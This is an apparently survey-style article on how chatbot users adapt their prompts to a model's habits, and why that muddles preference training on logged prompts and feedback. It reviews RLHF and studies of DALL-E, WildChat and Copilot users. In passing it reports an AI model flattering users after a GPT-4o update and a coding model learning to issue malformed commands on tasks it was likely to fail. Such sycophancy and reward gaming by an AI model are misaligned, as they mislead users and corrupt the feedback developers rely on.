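# How users adapt their prompts to a chatbot, and what this does to learning what they want

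## How a chatbot learns from the people who use it

People who use a chatbot regularly learn how it tends to respond and word their requests accordingly. The company behind the chatbot trains later versions partly on those requests and on people's reactions to the answers. It often treats both as plain evidence of what people want, even though people worded the requests to suit an earlier version.

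Suppose a user likes summaries of about 300 words and has noticed that her chatbot writes roughly twice the length she asks for. She asks for 150 words, gets 300, and clicks the thumbs-up. The developer's log records the request for 150 words, the 300-word answer and her approval, but not that she wanted 300 words when she asked for 150.

The developer could take the request at face value and train the next version to keep to the length people state. If the user then asks for 150 words again out of habit, she will get 150, half of what she wanted, even though the new model follows instructions better than the old one. The developer could instead go by the thumbs-up and train the next version to answer requests for 150 words with 300. That suits this user, but a newcomer who really wants 150 words gets double. Both readings of the log are reasonable, and the developer can't choose between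 them without knowing why she asked for 150.

The user has an intent t, which is what she wants from the exchange (here, a 300-word summary). She sends a prompt x and receives an answer y. The chatbot draws this answer at random, with some answers much more likely than others. Its response policy, written p(y|x), gives the probability of each answer y to each prompt x. The policy changes only when the developer ships a new version. It does not include t, because the chatbot receives only x. The user chose x with p in mind, which makes her prompt what game theorists call a best response to the policy.

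### Preference training

After its first training, on text from the web, a language model only continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Several further stages of training turn it into a chatbot. The stage that uses people's reactions is preference training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

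*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe for training a chatbot on people's preferences, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers to about 10,000 instructions. Then it had the model write several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked people which they preferred. It used their choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a number, how much people will like the answer. In the last stage, the chatbot answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have since added many more rounds of training, and training on mathematics and code that a program can check, but preference training remains one component.

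The reward model has to turn a pile of A-or-B choices into numbers. The usual tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person who sees prompt x prefers answer A to answer B:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,A) − r(x,B)))

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Suppose x is a request for a 150-word summary, answer A runs to 300 words and answer B to 150, and the reward model currently scores them 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, which means the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick A. To fit the model, the developer computes a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater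 picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. If she picks B, training moves the two scores closer together.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent. Comparisons can therefore rank the answers to a given prompt, but they cannot show whether any of them was worth having, or whether the user would have done better with another prompt. The reward r depends on x and y but not on t, so if some of the people who ask for 150 words want 300 and others want 150, the reward model combines their preferences into one score.

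With the reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy p that makes the following as large as possible:

average of r(x,y) − β × (distance of p from the starting policy)

The average is over prompts x from a dataset and answers y drawn from p(y|x). The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. The developer needs some penalty of this kind because a reward model is a poor guide to answers unlike those it was fitted on. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran into this problem with the twelfth version of its social chatbot. On prompts from live traffic, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. When real users tried the new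 version, their depth of engagement, which measures how much people used the chatbot among those who used it at all, fell by 2.9 percent.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

In the classic method, preferences come from people hired to give them. Once a chatbot is deployed, its users provide far more feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is what users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers side by side, or a written correction. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from behaviour, such as when a user rephrases her question, edits the answer before using it, switches to another model, or leaves.

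Developers have good reason to want implicit feedback. Users seldom comment on answers, and asking them to can be disruptive, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. In one collection of a million conversations, fewer than 4 percent contained any feedback. But behaviour is harder to interpret than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that data on clicks, copies and skips contain no definite negatives, because a user who did not copy an answer may still have liked it. Some answers are also more likely than others to draw any reaction. Lambert worries that developers adopt proxies such as a closed tab or a repeated question without examining how these measurements interact with later training and deployment.

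Sharma and colleagues also separate feedback from prompts. A prompt tries to prevent errors before the model answers, while feedback judges the answer afterwards. In a conversation, one message can be both. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who demands a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and replies that she said yes or no only. Her reply judges the first answer and prompts the next. The researchers turn such replies into training data without a reward model. The same model recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer, this time with the complaint included in its input. Where a word has become less probable, training makes that word less likely in future.

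### The retraining cycle

Companies typically discard what these conversations reveal, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues. Three developers have described doing otherwise.

Nie and colleagues at Meta give the fullest account, describing the company's social chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team logs conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and passes a sample to trained annotators, who compare pairs of answers. The team fits Bradley-Terry reward models to the annotators' choices, and smaller models to what users did, such as whether they gave a thumbs-up or continued the conversation within ten minutes. It then trains a new version, tests it against the old one for a week on randomly chosen users, and releases it. The team released eight versions this way between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them raised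 engagement.

The annotators' choices supply the main reward at Meta. The team found its models of user behaviour too easy to game for direct training, so it uses them only to help select among candidate answers. The drawback of relying on annotators is that they see x and the two answers but have to guess t. If they read the user's request for 150 words, they will probably prefer the answer that has 150. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Using a different judge guards against flattery but excludes the only person who knows the intent.

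OpenAI has used ratings from users in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, followed by trials on a small share of users in which the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs ratings. The update did well in the trials, but after release the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs signal was one of several changes that together weakened the main reward signal.

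Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has the fastest cycle on record. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they collect billions of tokens (word fragments) from use, convert users' responses into rewards, retrain the model, run checks and release an improved version as often as every five hours. Their measures of success include how often the model's edits stay in the user's code, which rose by 2.28 percent in one trial, and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up, which fell by 3.13 percent. At first the team discarded interactions in which the model issued a malformed command. Because these interactions never received a bad score, training taught the model to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

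The length of the cycle presumably affects how well users get to know a model. Meta's users had about a month with each version. If a model lasts only five hours, users don't have time to learn its quirks, though they can still learn what successive versions have in common.

### The assumption about prompts

In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the learner faces next. For example, a thermostat that switches on the heater will soon measure a higher temperature. In standard preference training, as Lambert puts it, the prompts come from a dataset, and the model's answer does not determine the next prompt.

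The notation shows what this takes for granted. Let Pr(t) be the mix of intents among users, and Pr(x|t) the probability that a user with intent t words it as x. Then

Pr(x) = Σ Pr(t) Pr(x|t), summed over all intents t

Pr(t|x) = Pr(t) Pr(x|t) / Pr(x)

The first line gives the mix of prompts that reaches the developer. The second, Bayes' rule, gives the meaning of a prompt, which is how likely each intent is to lie behind it. If neither Pr(t) nor Pr(x|t) depends on the policy p, then the mix of prompts and the meaning of each prompt are the same under every model. Developers who train on logged prompts usually assume that neither depends on p. For the user who asks for 150 words, Pr(x|t) does depend on p, because she would word the same wish differently to a chatbot that kept to the length she stated.

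Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that training on a large static dataset ignores how a deployed system changes its surroundings, though their main case is recommender systems. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) observes that prompts also shift over time, between groups of users and across regions. These shifts may have nothing to do with the model.

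Nie and colleagues at Meta trained the same starting model on two sets of prompts, one from the newest version's traffic and one from that of earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts gave 10.6 percent more depth of engagement, which suggests that prompts are not interchangeable across models. However, this advantage may come entirely from newer chatbot replies rather than from users changing their wording, because each "prompt" is the whole conversation so far, including the chatbot's earlier replies, and models copy the style of those replies. In another Meta experiment, the number of emojis per answer more than doubled during training even though the team had hidden all emojis from the reward model.

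However, prompts written for one model can evidently help train another. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained quite different models on 14,000 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, went from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on a test of instruction-following and also improved on the other benchmarks. But the benchmarks used the same fixed prompts before and after training, so they could not have shown whether a user's old wording had stopped working.

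A developer can test part of the assumption directly by randomly assigning users to two versions of the chatbot and comparing their prompts. It is harder to tell whether the same prompt still means the same thing, because logs don't record what users meant.

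## Choosing a prompt as a best response to the model

To work out what a logged prompt meant, a developer needs some account of how the user chose it. Economists usually assume that, given how the model behaves, the user picks the prompt that gives her the most value after subtracting the effort of writing it.

Let u(t,y) be the value of answer y to a user with intent t, and c(x) the cost of writing prompt x in time and thought. She can't choose y directly. She chooses x, and the response policy p(y|x) determines how likely each answer is, so the expected value of sending x is

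U(x) = Σ p(y|x) u(t,y) − c(x), summed over all answers y

Her best response is the prompt with the highest U(x) for a fixed p. It depends on both t and p because both appear in the formula.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys research that applies the same value-minus-cost formula to people evaluated by an algorithm, such as loan applicants who open extra credit accounts to raise their scores. Much of this research treats applicants as opponents, because they want the loan whether or not they are likely to repay it. By contrast, different chatbot users want different answers, and the developer usually wants to give each user the right one, so users who adapt their prompts are seldom trying to cheat.

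### The word-length example

Suppose the user who wants a 300-word summary has a chatbot that writes 1.5n words when asked for n, and the answer loses one point of value for every word over or under 300. All numbers take the same effort to type, so effort doesn't affect her choice. She should ask for the n that minimizes |1.5n − 300|, which is 200.

If she didn't know how this particular model behaves, she would ask for 300 words. This is her plain prompt. It gets her 450 words and loses her 150 points. The request for 200 is an adapted prompt, because she chose it for the way this model responds. She would ask for 150 if the model doubled the requested length, and for 300 if it kept to that length. In general, if the model multiplies lengths by k, a user who wants t words should ask for t/k.

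The user may be slightly wrong about the factor by which the model multiplies the length she asks for. If she wants t words and believes the factor is j when it is really k, she asks for t/j words, gets t × k/j, and loses t × |k/j − 1| points. For example, if she wants 300 words and guesses 1.2 when the factor is 1.5, she asks for 250 words, gets 375, and loses 75 points, half of what she would lose by not adapting.

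The effort of writing a prompt matters when the correction takes more than changing a number. Suppose a user can get the right length only by adding a sentence, and writing it bothers her as much as 20 surplus words. The user who wants 300 words adds the sentence because it removes 150 surplus words. A user who wants 30 words and gets 45 leaves it out because it would remove only 15.

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, work out this trade-off for a whole population. Each user has a taste, such as a preferred length for an abstract, and the tastes follow a bell curve. The AI produces the average by default, and a user can pay in effort to describe her own taste more precisely. In the case they plot, a user whose taste lies d standard deviations from the average chooses v, the weight that the AI gives to its default, so as to minimize

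v²d² + v(1 − v) − ½ ln v

The first two terms are the expected squared error in the answer, and the last is her effort, which is zero if she describes nothing (v = 1). Describing her taste is worth the effort only when d² exceeds 0.75, or d exceeds about 0.87. About 61 percent of users fall below that and accept the default. Users with rarer tastes explain more, and the rarest, in this case those beyond about four standard deviations, do the work themselves. Castro and colleagues assume that users know what the AI will do by default, which they concede is more realistic for experienced users.

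The best response is often a plain prompt. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, had several language models rate the methods. Asking directly came out best overall because it is quick and easy, but the survey recommends more elaborate methods where factual accuracy is critical.

In real models, the ratio of actual to requested length varies with the request. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that most models overshoot short targets and undershoot long ones. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), most of eight newer models kept close to caps of 50 to 200 words, but Grok 4 wrote only 54 percent of a 200-word cap. With a cap of 1,000 words, Grok 4 averaged 280 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881. A short answer doesn't break a cap, but a user who wanted 300 words from Grok 4 and knew only how to set a cap would, on average, have received slightly too few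 even with a cap of 1,000.

### Kinds of adaptation

The most familiar adaptation is adding detail. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe and gets a beef stew will say next time that she is vegetarian and has half an hour. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They compared the first and last wordings of 203 queries that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of these queries, the last wording added information. Of those 176, 45 percent added scope (such as a period or place), 37 percent technical terms, and 33 percent preferences about the answer.

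Such detail can make a model's answers much more accurate. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on factual questions with and without the detail that identifies what the question is about. Removing it cut the share of correct answers from 59.9 to 31.8 percent. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only about a third of the time.

Users also leave out what the model will ignore or guess. A person who pastes in a foreign letter may learn that "to English" is enough. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9 to 48.0 percent. Some of the fall reflects longer conversations, in which users can write "do the same for the rest" without naming the action again, but among opening messages the share still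 fell from 67.6 to 55.4 percent. Šekrst and Karlić caution that ChatGPT gained many new users between 2023 and 2025, so the change does not necessarily mean that any individual user changed their habits.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out, using 60 plausible requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. That figure was 70.7 percent for requirements about format but only 22.9 percent for those that apply in special circumstances, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Performance dropped by up to 19 percent as prompts listed more requirements, so a shorter prompt can be the best response even for a user who doesn't mind typing.

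Users leave out some information to keep the model from using it badly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who word their questions neutrally to hide which answer they would like, because they expect the chatbot to agree with them.

Users can exaggerate a request to compensate for a bias they know the chatbot has. In the request for 200 words, the user misstates the desired length to offset the chatbot's error. Similarly, a writer who wants frank comments on a draft may ask for "brutal" ones if she has found that the chatbot gives gentler comments than she asks for.

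Other users rely on phrases that trigger a particular behaviour. In *Claude Code*, the programmer Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code. The documentation listed four commands for increasing amounts of computation: "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink". The word "ultrathink" means little to anyone who has not used the tool.

Finally, users supply false context. A user might say she is a nurse to get a plain answer about a dose, or attribute her own essay to a rival to avoid flattery. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested promising the model a tip of up to $1,000 for a perfect response, a trick taken from a social media post. Such false claims leave the developer with a wrong fact about the user, as well as a request that may not reflect what she wants.

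### Under-specified queries

A query is under-specified if it leaves out something the model needs to know to give a good answer. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues sampled 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a dataset published in 2023, and used a language model to classify them. They reported in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) that more than 23 percent of the queries were severely under-specified. One person in the sample wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and that they didn't know why.

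A newer study reports a much higher figure. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) had GPT-4o label 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and it marked more than 75 percent as underspecified. But they had kept only English questions of 15 to 100 characters, which leave little room for detail, and they defined as underspecified any query too vague for a concrete answer. Users had also sent these questions to GPT-4 models, so the conversations are hardly more recent than those in the first study. The two figures therefore don't show that people have become vaguer.

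People can also write vague questions even when no chatbot rewards them for it. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) found that between 16 percent and more than half of the questions in standard question-answering tests are underspecified, though nobody was relying on a chatbot's habits to fill in the gaps.

With real users, it is harder to identify why a question is vague. Herlihy and colleagues say that people are often unable, or "rationally unwilling", to spell out their goals. A classifier that reads only the query can't distinguish a user who doesn't realize what is missing from one who has learned that this chatbot guesses well enough.

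The model's behaviour can make vagueness worthwhile. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when a query was severely under-specified. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game with invented payoffs in which the user asks either a vague or a detailed question. If the model always answers directly, she gets 1 from a vague question and 0 from a detailed one, so she stays vague. If it asks for clarification, giving detail raises her payoff from 1 to 2, so her best response is now a detailed question, even though her intent is the same.

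### Other reasons for a change of wording

A prompt is adapted if the same user, with the same intent, would word her request differently after getting used to a model that responds differently.

This comparison separates adaptation from a change in what she wants. If she reads the 300-word summary, decides that 200 words would be better and asks for 200 from a chatbot that keeps to the stated length, her intent has changed and she is stating it directly. The two are easy to confuse in real logs. Some of the researchers whom Wen and colleagues studied may have narrowed their queries because the agent had misinterpreted the original ones, and others because they had learned from its first answer what to ask. The comparison also excludes random rewording, since a user who writes "summarize" one day and "sum up" the next would vary just as much with any other model.

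Steering is different because a steering user looks beyond the current model. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, distinguish a "naive" user, who best-responds at each step as if the algorithm did not learn from her, from a "strategic" user, who anticipates what it will learn. "Adapting" describes the first user better than "naive", since she may have worked out, for example, that her chatbot overshoots by half.

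An adapting user who wants a 300-word summary asks for 200 words and gets 300. A steering user might instead ask for 300, get 450 and give the answer a thumbs-down, accepting a bad summary now in the hope that a later version of the model will keep to the requested length. People already do this with social media feeds, and *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) mentions tutorials on how to "train" them. Telling a chatbot to keep its answers short from now on isn't steering, because the instruction only becomes part of later prompts in the conversation and doesn't change p(y|x).

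### Copied tips, false beliefs and old habits

Many people get the wording of their prompts from others. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, interviewed 20 people while they used Microsoft's Copilot. One had repeatedly looked up prompts online after seeing social media posts that advised telling ChatGPT to assume it was an expert. If a tip works, copying it counts as adaptation even when the copier has never tested it, because somebody else found out how the model responds and a different tip would have spread if the model were different.

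If a user copies a useless tip and never checks it, she would have used it whatever the model did, so her prompt is neither adapted to the model nor a best response to it. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested the plausible tip of asking a programming agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. Across six models, this multiplied the amount of reasoning text by between 2.4 and 7.4 without a comparable gain in success. The tip first seemed to raise success on hard tasks by 4.8 percentage points, but the gain shrank to 0.4 points in a more careful check. A user who tried the tip only a few times could easily overestimate it in the same way and keep using it.

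A false belief about the model can still produce an adapted prompt. Suppose a user wants a 300-word summary and has noticed that the chatbot's summaries run long, but wrongly thinks it doubles the length she requests. She asks for 150 words and gets 225, so she has adapted to the model's behaviour but overcorrected. Mistakes about the cause of the behaviour can be harmless. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users may attribute to the model what comes from the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company adds to a conversation. Someone who blames the model for long answers will still ask for the right number of words, because p describes the whole product as she experiences it. But companies can change these instructions quickly, as xAI did several times in one week for a function of its chatbot Grok.

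An old habit may stop being a best response when the product changes. According to the website Decode Claude, typing "ultrathink" in Claude Code used to give the model 31,999 tokens for thinking, until Anthropic retired the keyword in January 2026 and turned thinking on by default. Users who kept typing it gained nothing until a later release, recorded in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, brought the keyword back.

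Users who leave requirements out of their prompts are especially exposed to model updates. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance dropped by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

Some prompting habits come from using other tools. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found that people with long experience of search engines tend to write self-contained queries to ChatGPT, while frequent users of voice assistants give it commands. These are still plain prompts if the user is new to the chatbot, since she chose them without knowing how it behaves. A plain prompt is therefore not always a full or natural statement of what someone wants.

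### Learning by trial and error

Users don't compute expected values before asking for a summary, and the definition doesn't require them to, since it concerns which prompt a user ends up with. She can get there by trial and error, asking for 300 words, getting 450, trying 250, getting 375, and then trying 200. She need not know the factor by which the model overshoots, or even be aware that she has changed her habits.

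People do seem to learn this way. Seymour and colleagues found that participants learned their methods mainly by trial and error, with some help from friends and social media. None mentioned guidance from the companies. A participant in *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) described refining prompts several times to get the right answer, and others complained of the time and mental effort this took.

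That effort gives users a reason to stop early, and they can only compare the wordings they think of. Seymour and colleagues recorded strategies that often conflicted, with some people trying to be as descriptive as possible and others trying to be direct and concise. Everyone used the same chatbot, Copilot, for much the same two tasks, so they probably had not all found the best wording. But they were new to Copilot and had had little chance to learn how it responds.

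Exact best response is therefore an idealization, and a user may well adjust her prompt only partway. Suppose she wants 300 words, asks for 250, and accepts the 375 she gets. A developer who takes her request literally will conclude that she wants 250 words. One who knows about the factor of 1.5 and assumes that she has fully allowed for it will conclude that she wants 375.

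## How far real users adapt their prompts

The best measurement of how much people adapt comes from image generators rather than chatbots. In a December 2023 experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to one of OpenAI's DALL-E models (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*). About half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from people writing different prompts. But studies of chat logs find that most people soon stop changing how they write.

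### The DALL-E experiment

Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, with their earlier results shown beside the target. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 automatically revising each prompt first. Participants didn't know which model they had or that their prompts might be rewritten.

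The target picture determines what users are trying to produce, which a log never records, and random assignment makes the groups alike on average. If one group writes systematically different prompts, the difference must be due to the model.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and used CLIP to measure how similar each was to the target. CLIP is a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24 percent longer, and this gap grew with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

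Jahani and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from the model alone by running prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Similarity rose by 0.0084, or 51 percent of the total gain. The other 49 percent is the difference between these replayed prompts and the ones that people wrote while using DALL-E 3. The researchers also ran the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2, where they did no better than prompts written for DALL-E 2, so the longer descriptions helped only with a model that could follow them.

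The even split is only a rough estimate. The part due to prompting has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95 percent interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so adaptation could account for anything from less than a tenth of the gain to most of it. People using DALL-E 2 had also been adapting their prompts to that model, so the comparison measures what users lose by bringing prompts from an old model to a new one. That is probably less than they would lose by never adapting at all.

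Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite people's prompts erased 58 percent of the gain from DALL-E 3. People whose prompts were rewritten still beat those using DALL-E 2, but by only 0.0069. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added unrequested details or slightly changed the meaning. Extra detail may well help someone who has only a vague idea and wants an attractive image, but it hurts someone trying to match a particular picture. Rewriting may also make it harder to learn from a failed attempt, since the user can't tell whether her own words or GPT-4's caused the error.

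### Better models and effort

Jahani and colleagues use a small model to explain why a better image generator might change how people write. If θ is the generator's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort she puts into her prompts, the quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Each unit of effort costs her k, so she chooses x to maximize Q − kx. Her best effort and the quality it gets her are

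x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

Image quality rises with both the model's capacity and the user's skill, and skill matters less as capacity grows. Consistent with this, the weakest participants in the experiment gained the most from DALL-E 3. The part of the gain that came from adapting prompts did not differ detectably between weak and strong participants.

Jahani and colleagues add that a better model encourages people to put in more effort, but by their formula this holds only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. For a user with s = 1 and k = 0.1, the best level of effort rises from 3.5 to 3.7 when capacity θ goes from 0.2 to 0.25, but falls from 3.2 to 2.3 when θ goes from 0.5 to 1. In the second case, keeping her effort at 3.2 would have raised quality from 0.8 to 0.96, but she prefers a quality of 0.9 with less effort.

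Adapting to a better model can mean writing more or writing less. People wrote more for DALL-E 3, which could use the detail. Šekrst and Karlić found that ChatGPT users left more out of their prompts in 2025 than in 2023. Fragments and pasted text without any instruction rose from 23.8 to 40.0 percent of indirect requests, which are those not phrased as a command or a factual question.

### Evidence from earlier models

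People had already changed their prompts in similar ways outside the laboratory. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts that people sent to the image generator Midjourney in early 2023 through a public channel on the chat platform Discord. They grouped the prompts into 107,051 threads, each a series of attempts at one picture. In the 645 threads with ten or more prompts, later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more of what the researchers call magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little to the description of a scene but which users believe improve the image.

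Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered two explanations. Users may notice that they left out something important and add it, which would explain why sentences became longer and grammatically more complex. Or users may drift towards language the model handles best, which would explain the magic words, the increase in repeated words, and the fall in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers found evidence for both explanations but did not estimate how much each contributes. They warned that if users drift towards the model's language, training on their prompts could reinforce it.

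Only the drift is clearly adaptation, because users may make other changes just to add something they forgot. Someone who forgot to mention that the boy in her picture has a laptop, for example, would have had to add it for any image generator. The DALL-E experiment avoids this problem because people in both groups could forget things, and the decomposition counts only the difference between the groups.

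The changes on Midjourney were also small. A classifier given only the prompt predicted whether the user had requested a larger version of the image, which usually means she liked it. It was right 58.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Perplexity also tends to fall as texts get longer, so some of that trend may reflect the added detail.

Even before ChatGPT, people developed different prompting habits with different language models. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, gave 342 people multiple-choice quizzes and let them consult one of four models on half of the questions. One user of Davinci, a version of GPT-3 not trained to follow instructions, found that typing "cancer is caused by" and letting the model finish the sentence worked better than asking what causes cancer. A user of TextBabbage, a smaller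 model that was trained to follow instructions, began pasting in the answer choices after getting vague replies without them. Over the course of the quiz, the share of prompts that included the choices rose for all four models, and it rose most for TextBabbage.

In the quizzes, people also phrased fewer prompts as questions over time, whichever model they had, which makes this trend harder to attribute to the models. The same happened when another 350 people used the models to solve crosswords. People may have been learning about the task as much as about the model. In the crosswords, for instance, their prompts came to look more like the clues.

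People can adapt to a language model without knowing they are dealing with one. Tanguy, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had people play a game in which two partners try to arrive at the same word. Players changed their strategy when their partner was a language model instead of a human, whether or not they knew which it was.

### Habits in chat logs

Chat logs record what people do when nobody has given them a task. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) follows 7,955 users through 139,535 sessions between April 2023 and May 2024. The sessions come from WildChat, a dataset whose creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in return for permission to publish the conversations.

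Zhu and colleagues separated the request in each session's opening message, such as "write a Python program", from the wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". They measured how much each part differed from the same user's earlier messages. Regular users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, about two in every three sessions. But they used only two to four kinds of wording, most of which they had found within about five sessions.

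Early wording also tended to last. Users who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. This doesn't prove that early sessions form the habit, because a polite person is likely to be polite throughout. Zhu and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences statistically, but they make no causal claims.

A user whose wording stays the same may already have adapted. Once she has found the wording that works best for her with a model, she has no reason to change it until the model changes, so quick adaptation and habit can look the same in a log.

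Users' requests did not become more alike as they gained experience, as they should have if one way of wording a request worked best for everybody. Perhaps many wordings work equally well, or perhaps people keep the first one that works well enough. Zhu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, arguing that chatbots give a passable answer to almost anything, so users have little reason to try something else.

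The other finding concerns 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available. Their last few opening messages to GPT-3.5 were nearly identical in wording. Their first few to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a newcomer's early messages differ from one another. If only habit mattered, the wording should have stayed the same. However, these users chose to switch and may have brought different tasks to GPT-4. Messages from two periods would also be expected to differ more than messages from one period. It is also unknown whether the new wording suited GPT-4 any better, because WildChat contains no ratings.

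Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had more reliable data on individuals. They studied 11,905 people who started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, chosen so that light and heavy users were both well represented. They compared the first quarter of each person's days of use with the last quarter. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from all new users to see how the whole population was changing.

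Individuals changed little. Their messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by 0 to 2 percent. The changes in the population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks from their first conversations, so practice can't explain most of their advantage.

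Overall behavior changed mainly because new users arrived with different habits, not because existing users changed theirs. Between the first and last ten days of the study, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of conversations, while requests to write a text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who used Copilot on only one to four days and so had little time to learn. Those who started later behaved differently from those who started earlier, and these differences matched the overall trend.

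### The warning about WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and concluded that its users are far from typical. Programming made up 14.5 percent of conversations among WildChat's light users, compared with 5.1 percent among Copilot's. Creative writing made up 21.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent. WildChat users' mix of tasks and subjects was most like that of Copilot's heaviest users, presumably because few casual users look for a chatbot on Hugging Face.

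Much of the dataset's later traffic consists of near-identical prompts that seem to come from automated programs rather than people. The dataset also identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so someone who changes networks may appear as two users, and a family that shares a connection may appear as one.

The sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied end before the worst of the automated traffic, but the other problems remain. Many of their users had probably tried ChatGPT elsewhere and may have done some of their exploring before the log begins, which would make wording appear to settle faster than it does. The same caution applies to any estimate of how typical users write that relies on WildChat, including the high share of underspecified questions that Kirsten and colleagues reported.

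### Why the laboratory and the logs disagree

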